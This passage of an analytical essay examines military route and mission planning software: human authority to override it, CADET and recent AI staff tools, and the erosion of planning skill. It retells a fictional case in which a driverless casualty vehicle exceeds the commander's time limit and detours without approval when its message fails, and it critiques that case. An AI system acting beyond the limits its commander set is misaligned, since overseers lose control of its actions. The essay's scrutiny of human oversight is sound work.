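change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

Shared awareness measures how closely the person's picture of the situation matches the software's. Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35. The effects of awareness and uncertainty cancel (0.0875 each), so the software's authority rises at 0.18 per unit of time. With trust and awareness at those levels, uncertainty would have to exceed 1.07 before authority began to fall. That is about three times its starting value, which Maathuis and Cools already call elevated. Uncertainty therefore does little to limit the software's authority as long as people trust it.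 In the simulation, trust then collapsed and the software abruptly lost its authority.

Maathuis and Cools simulated a strike on an air-defence network using assumed parameter values, so their numbers don't describe real staffs. Abruptly withdrawing permission is still a plausible problem for route planning. If software lost its permission to reroute convoys whenever the weather worsened, planners would have to take over all the rerouting during the storm. A gentler rule might first narrow the corridor in which the software can reroute, and withdraw permission only if the weather got even worse.

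### Giving a machine the commander's intent

Hepworth and colleagues would replace meaningful human control, the usual standard in debates about autonomous weapons, with meaningful human command, because nobody can approve every decision when communications fail. They define meaningful human control as direct oversight of a system with the ability to intervene. Under meaningful human command, the commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine chooses how to carry out the task within them. They base this on mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how.

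They illustrate it with a fictional casualty evacuation. A soldier needs surgery, but enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander uses a driverless ground vehicle. It offers him three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one under trees, and a well-hidden one that is steep and slow. He picks the second and tells the vehicle to prioritise concealment over speed. It must report at once if its risk of detection rises above the normal limit, and notify him with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the travel time.

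On dry ground the vehicle slows down to raise less dust. This adds 2 to 3 per cent, so it carries on and sends a short message. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but it doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour. The commander receives the news partway through the detour and approves, and the casualty reaches the hospital.

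Here the machine exceeds the person's limit, which reverses the usual question about override. The commander's order specified when the vehicle should notify him, but not whether it should wait for an answer or what it should do if the message failed. He approved the detour only after the vehicle had committed to it, when a refusal might have caused a longer delay than the detour itself. Hepworth and colleagues present the outcome as a success for mission command, but they invented it. If the detour had led into an ambush, the same decision would have looked like a machine exceeding its authority.

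The percentage limit covers only time. On the 30-minute valley route, 5 per cent is a minute and a half, so taking the ridge, which takes 20 per cent longer, would require a message to the commander. A detour across a soft field that added one minute would not, even if the truck was much more likely to get stuck. A commander who wanted to use this method for convoys would also need a limit on the chance of bogging. He would have to trust the software's estimate of that chance, which may be what his drivers doubt.

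The term comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who gave it a somewhat different meaning. According to Hepworth and colleagues, Devitt proposed instructions that would set out in advance what a system may do in a range of situations, modelled on the directives patients write about their future medical care. A convoy leader can give people such instructions too. The instruction "If the ford is above the post and you can't reach me, take the bridge" fills the gap in the evacuation order and works equally well for a driver and a driverless truck.

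Meaningful human command also spreads accountability across the unit, through its established rules and doctrine. This reflects how route mistakes happen. If a truck sinks, the analyst who entered the soil data and the commander who chose the weights may both have contributed. But when people share accountability, each can blame the others. A unit could reduce this risk by naming one person to answer for each kind of decision: the analyst for the data, the commander for the accepted risk, and the convoy leader for leaving the route.

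### When authority exists only on paper

A driver with a written right to refuse may still be unable to use it. She needs time to stop, enough information to know that a ford is dangerous, and some confidence that the army won't punish her if she is wrong. Hepworth and colleagues find some of these conditions in existing definitions of meaningful human control, which commonly require training, clear information, a real means of intervening and enough time to understand what is happening. The definitions also call for an accountability framework, but that doesn't necessarily protect her from blame, and a harsh framework could make her less willing to refuse.

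Advance instructions are one way to deal with the shortage of time, because the driver no longer has to wait for permission, but they work only for situations that someone foresaw. To address the lack of information, the system can show the reason for a marking and the age of the data to whoever has the authority to overrule it. The RoboLeader experiments suggest that this person also needs to know when data is too old to rely on.

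Protection from blame is harder to provide. Civil aviation in the United States offers a partial model. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension. A transport unit could likewise avoid using its record of overrides for discipline, except in cases of recklessness. Drivers would then have less reason to write "flooded" when they meant "I wasn't sure", so the record would be more accurate. However, soldiers know that investigators would want to see everything after a death.

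Some accountability has to remain, or drivers would have no reason to avoid needless detours. A fair inquiry would ask the same questions of a driver who followed the route and one who left it: what she could see, what she had heard, and how long she had to decide. Drivers will learn more from how their leader applies the rule than from its wording. If he reprimands one for turning back at a ford that proved shallow, the others may well drive into the next ford.

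## Do faster planning tools leave enough time and skill to disagree?

A planner with full authority to override the software still needs time to find a route's faults and enough skill to work out a better one. Faster software can reduce both. It may produce more plans than she can check, and if it makes nearly all of them, she gets little practice at planning routes herself.

Speed doesn't have to shorten the checking. Suppose she has an hour to plan a convoy's move, and planning by hand takes 50 minutes, which leaves 10 to check the result. If software produces the plan in one minute, she has 59. But her headquarters may respond to the faster software by asking for more plans. If she has T minutes for n plans, and each takes p minutes to produce, then

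checking time per plan = T/n − p

The planner has 9 minutes for each plan if she must deliver six in the hour, slightly less than when she worked by hand, and 2 minutes for each if she must deliver twenty.

### CADET and the two teams

In the early 2000s, US Army officers tried out the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET), which Kott, Budd and colleagues built and describe in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016). Normally a commander sketches a plan, and three or four staff officers spend two to eight hours turning it into a schedule of tasks, routes, supplies and expected losses. CADET produced the schedule in about 20 seconds on a laptop. It expanded a sketch of up to 20 tasks into as many as 500 actions, found routes with a version of Dijkstra's algorithm, and added likely enemy reactions. If it couldn't meet a constraint, such as an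 arrival time, it finished the plan anyway and highlighted the problem so an officer could fix it or accept the risk.

In interviews with the developers, some planners called tactical planning more art than science, and others expected software to produce plans that an enemy could predict. An Army laboratory at Fort Leavenworth examined these fears with two teams of eight majors and lieutenant colonels. One team went through a brigade's planning process by hand, and the other used CADET and related tools. The team with the software produced plans of comparable quality much faster, and the experimenters saw no evidence that the software encouraged planning by formula.

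Each side had only one team, so differences between the officers could have caused any difference in the results or hidden one. The laboratory had also helped to fund CADET and had chosen it for one of its own programmes. The result is some evidence that experienced officers can use such a tool without producing an obviously worse plan. It provides almost no evidence about predictability, because an enemy learns to predict a staff from many plans, and each team's work in a single experiment could look original.

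### Nine judges and a tidy plan

The developers also ran a blind comparison of CADET's schedules with those that Army staffs had written for the same five brigade attacks in past exercises. A retired officer first reviewed CADET's schedules, changing or deleting no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the entries. To hide where the schedules came from, the developers made two versions of each, one that looked handmade and one that looked computer-made. Nine officers, mostly active-duty colonels and lieutenant colonels, each graded four of the 20 versions.

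CADET's plans averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the human staffs' plans 4.4, on a scale where 5 meant typical Army work. Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET saved time without loss of quality, but the sample is too small to rule out a loss of quality. Nine judges graded four packages each, which gives 36 assessments, and the grades had a standard deviation of about 2. If half the assessments were of CADET's plans, the true difference could plausibly be from one and a half points in the staffs' favour to one point in CADET's. The judges graded the plans on paper, so the study did not test whether the units would have arrived on time.

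The disguises produced a bigger gap in grades than the software did. The human plans averaged 3.9 in their original style. Their overall average of 4.4 implies that they scored about 5 after the developers corrected the spelling and standardised the terms. With so few grades this could be chance, but a real effect would be worrying, since software now produces tidy documents whether or not their contents are right.

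The time saving is clearer, though its size is uncertain. Nobody recorded how long the original staffs worked, so people who had seen similar exercises estimated about 16 person-hours per plan. CADET's plans took about 0.4 person-hours, nearly all of it for the retired officer's 20-minute review, excluding the time needed to enter the sketch. For a plan with 300 actions, that review would allow an average of four seconds per action.

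Officers who used CADET also gave up some of their chances to intervene. They could expand a plan about ten subtasks at a time and change it along the way, but they usually did this only a few times before they were confident enough in the software to have it complete the whole plan at once. A planner who works this way doesn't see the valley route until fuel, escorts and arrival times already depend on it, so changing the route means changing those too.

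They also had trouble understanding CADET's schedule, although it used the Army's standard layout. Kott and colleagues suggest that the layout works as shorthand for a person's own reasoning but is much less useful for presenting someone else's. A staff that receives a plan in 20 seconds has to spend some of the saved time finding out why the trucks take the ridge, which it would already know if it had argued over the plan for three hours.

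### An order dictated at the map

CADET needed formal inputs, such as unit strengths and time constraints, but newer tools accept ordinary speech. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, three captains who served on the staff of a 101st Airborne Division brigade, describe a recent exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Twelve hours into planning, the lead plans officer stood at a map and spent 20 minutes talking through a defensive operation, including the terrain and routes. An AI tool drafted the brigade's order from the transcript within half an hour. The staff produced three complete orders this way, each in about 23 hours.

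The officers kept the main decisions for themselves. They worked out the possible plans by hand at the map, and the commander set the intent, chose the decisive operation, accepted the risks and signed the orders. The AI extracted tasks from the division's order, kept timelines consistent and drafted text. A planner in this brigade would not have to override the valley route, because she would have chosen her own route before the AI wrote anything. She would still have to check that the draft described it correctly.

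The drafts contained wrong unit names, inverted phase lines (lines on the map that coordinate movement), and names for control measures that did not exist. Some travel times were off by 30 to 60 minutes. An officer would probably notice if the 36-minute ridge trip appeared as 96 minutes, but a 60-minute error in an eight-hour road march is easy to miss unless the officer calculates the time from distance and speed. The captains say the section chiefs caught these errors, but the captains could not have counted any that everyone missed. They had also introduced the tools themselves and had no second staff for comparison.

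In *Enhancing Mission Analysis*, Weist and Kepley (2026) describe a test at the Army's Command and General Staff College that compared 14 students working mostly by hand with two students who built AI agents. Both teams carried out mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out its tasks, limits and circumstances before it develops a plan. The larger team took about five hours and the pair took two. The AI's text was often clearer, but it left out risk assessments, an omission Weist and Kepley attribute to gaps in the instructions.

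Terrain was a weakness. The intelligence agent accurately described the modified combined obstacle overlay but could not draw it. It worked from doctrine, the base order and its intelligence annex, so it could describe the ground only as well as those documents did. If the annex had not mentioned the flood, the agent could not have accounted for it. Setting up the agents took one of the two hours and generating the products took the other, with no separate time for checking the products.

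### Thirty-six per cent faster than what?

The best-known figure for the new tools comes from Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page advertising an eBook to commanders and their staffs. Scale AI makes the software for Thunderforge, a programme run by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Thunderforge is meant to automate staff work, help draft plans and run AI wargames. It is in use at the US commands for Europe and the Pacific.

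*Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary from October, gives a fuller version of the claim. It attributes the figure to independent testing by "a leading defense research organization", which found that planning teams finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with equal or better results. Neither page identifies that organisation, the sponsor of the test, the number of teams or who judged quality. It is also unclear whether the teams used Thunderforge itself. The tester may well have been independent, but the claim can be publicly traced only to the company that sells the product.

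The advertisement also promises a 36 per cent cut in "strategic and operational planning time", although the test covered only mission analysis. If mission analysis takes a third of a staff's planning time, cutting it by 36 per cent shortens the whole process by only 12 per cent.

Larger speed-ups come from US Air Force experiments in matching aircraft and weapons to targets. Breaking Defense (2025) describes one in which people wrote three options in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. If an officer needs two minutes to check each option, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, longer than people took to write three. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is developing AI to plan drone routes because experts may otherwise have to plan hundreds or thousands of missions. Someone checking 1,000 routes in an eight-hour shift would have about 29 seconds for each.

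Light checking is reasonable if the options are good enough. In a later Air Force experiment, 97 per cent of the options from the best AI tools were viable, compared with 48 per cent of those that people wrote in about 19 minutes, according to an official account quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). A staff with a tool that good would do better to start from its options than to write its own. But the 97 per cent figure covers only the best tools, and none of the options in the experiment depended on soil. Planning algorithms in other recent Air Force tests made subtle errors, and Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, reports that some early results across the US services have fallen short of the hype.

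Scale AI expects software to do much of the checking too. It describes agents that would run thousands of simulations overnight to test a plan's assumptions. That could catch an unrealistic timetable. But if every run uses the same map, with the valley floor marked dry and passable at 20 km/h, every simulated convoy will get through even though the real valley is flooded.

### Language models and the shape of the ground

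Language models have had particular trouble with maps. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report that models lacked "real geospatial reasoning", reliable calculation and long-term memory in experiments at the US Army War College with officers of the Army's northern command. They cite a 2025 paper by Barry and Wilcox for this finding but do not name the model tested. In a separate war game on 18 July 2025, the college used Scale AI's Donovan system, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

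GPT-4o dates from 2024, and far more capable models have replaced it, so the finding is a poor guide to what a model can do with a map in late 2026. The staff college's agents ran on models roughly at the level of GPT-4.1, which is also old. The brigade's wrong travel times show that such errors reached a working headquarters, but the captains don't name their models either. *Media Monitor* and Scale AI's advertisement give no separate result for terrain. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* argues more broadly that without tests designed for military use, the armed forces may simply make bad decisions faster.

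A language model does not need to reason about terrain if it can pass the question to route-planning software, which finds the lowest-cost route on the cost map. The model could still enter the wrong vehicle or destination, or describe the result wrongly in the order. A human planner can catch these mistakes by comparing the order with the map, which takes much less time than planning the route again.

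The July 2025 game shows how a quick answer can waste time. Donovan's first recommendation did not account for resource limits, and the team built on it for half an hour before noticing. Even then, one player defended the plan because "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf advise staffs to think about a problem before asking an AI, and to stop and work without the tool whenever it starts to weaken their understanding of the plan.

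### When the connection fails

A staff may also lose its software during an operation. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) argues that the US military should assume that most future operations will take place with poor or no connectivity. Defence and AI companies helped fund the report, and some may sell equipment for such conditions, though its publisher, the Atlantic Council, says donors have no control over the content.

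Recent exercises support the concern. *美陸軍邁向數位化作戰 官兵仍堅守實體地圖為備援* (方, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of a *Business Insider* report, describes US soldiers testing a new digital command system under jamming at Fort Irwin, California. The system kept working in a limited way for some soldiers, but others could not use it at all. Captain Mohamed Elmaola valued the digital map for its speed but also carried a paper map and kept it up to date.

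*US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy* (Sampson, December 2026) reported that the Army was renewing its emphasis on map and compass skills because soldiers may have to fight without GPS or radio. A driver can use a compass to reach the ridge road when her screen goes blank, but she also needs other knowledge to choose between the ridge and the valley, such as how rain affects the valley floor.

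A language model that runs on a company's servers stops working when the connection is lost. The brigade at Fort Polk relied on connected, unclassified tools, and its captains recommend that staffs rehearse planning without them. Route search needs much less computing power, and CADET needed only a laptop more than twenty years ago. A route planner stored on the planner's own computer would keep producing routes, but from the last map it received. If the link failed an hour before a colleague marked the flood, she would still get the valley route, with no warning of the change. The screen should show when the map was last updated. Her paper map needs a date too, because it becomes outdated just as quickly unless somebody keeps marking it.

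### Losing the skill, or never learning it

Many military writers expect planning software to erode skill, but direct evidence is harder to find. Seck (2026), in *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?*, reports on a yearlong study that will use virtual reality to compare what people notice and remember with and without navigation aids. The study had produced no results when she wrote in June. Even a clear result would only show what people observe during a journey, which is only part of choosing a route.

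The closest evidence from route planning is the experiment with Moon walks described earlier. People who let the software fill in the path learned less about the route than those who placed every waypoint themselves. A planner who doesn't understand a route will find it harder to object to or repair. But nobody tested whether these people had become worse at planning their next route by hand. To measure a loss of skill, researchers would have to test planners without software, let some of them use it for several months, and then test everyone without it again.

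Weist and Kepley argue, against the pessimists, that AI can sharpen a staff's skills by relieving it of routine synthesis and leaving more time for framing problems and exercising judgement. Their experiment did not test this, since it measured what the teams produced and not what the students could do afterwards. The argument also assumes that the routine work teaches nothing. A new planner learns what a reasonable travel time looks like by adding up travel times, and she needs that knowledge to notice when a draft is wrong by half an hour.

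The successful trials mostly involved people who had learned to plan without the tools. The officers at Fort Leavenworth had 11 to 23 years of active service, and the developers chose a retired officer to correct CADET's schedules. These results may not hold for a lieutenant who has used planning software since her first exercise, because she may never learn to plan without it. Reid (2026), in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, treats this problem as a question of which skills an army that relies on AI must still require. For overriding a route, these would include estimating times by hand and judging from a map where the ground is likely to be soft.

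### Where the saved time goes

The best reply to these worries is that a staff can spend the time it saves on checking. Ground, Kott and Budd (2016), in *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations*, point out that when CADET calculates a route early, there is time to reconnoitre it. They also list common manual planning errors that the software can prevent or flag, such as assigning a supporting unit that is out of range. A planner who no longer has to look for these errors can concentrate on information the software doesn't have.

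In the valley example, reconnaissance was worth a delay of a few minutes at most, so a 40-minute patrol made no sense. If software cuts planning from 50 minutes to one, the same patrol can return before the trucks are due to leave, provided that a patrol is available and headquarters doesn't bring the departure forward.

Some of the saved time may also go to the people who know the ground. In US Army practice, a headquarters uses no more than a third of the available time and leaves the rest to its subordinate units. The brigade at Fort Polk kept to this rule, so its 23 hours of planning left its battalions at least 46. A convoy leader could use some of those hours to drive the first few kilometres of the route or ask the last unit to use it what it found.

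How staffs use the saved time is less certain. The captains report that AI gave them more time to judge the quality of their plans, and their executive officer had it generate awkward questions for the staff to answer, such as what would happen if the main attack broke through half an hour early. That is a good use of a fast tool, but the captains give no record of how the staff spent the hours. In the convoy simulations described earlier, adding route suggestions made participants feel less busy but didn't help them spot more threats. CADET's users mostly chose not to spend their saved time stepping through the plan.

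A headquarters can protect the time planners need to question the software's route by setting the departure time before anyone runs the software, and by limiting how many plans each person has to produce. It can maintain their skill by having them work out every tenth route by hand. Over 100 convoys, at 50 minutes each, that would use about a tenth of the time the software saves. If the planner finishes her route before she sees the software's, the staff can compare the two and look into any large difference while there is still time to send a patrol.
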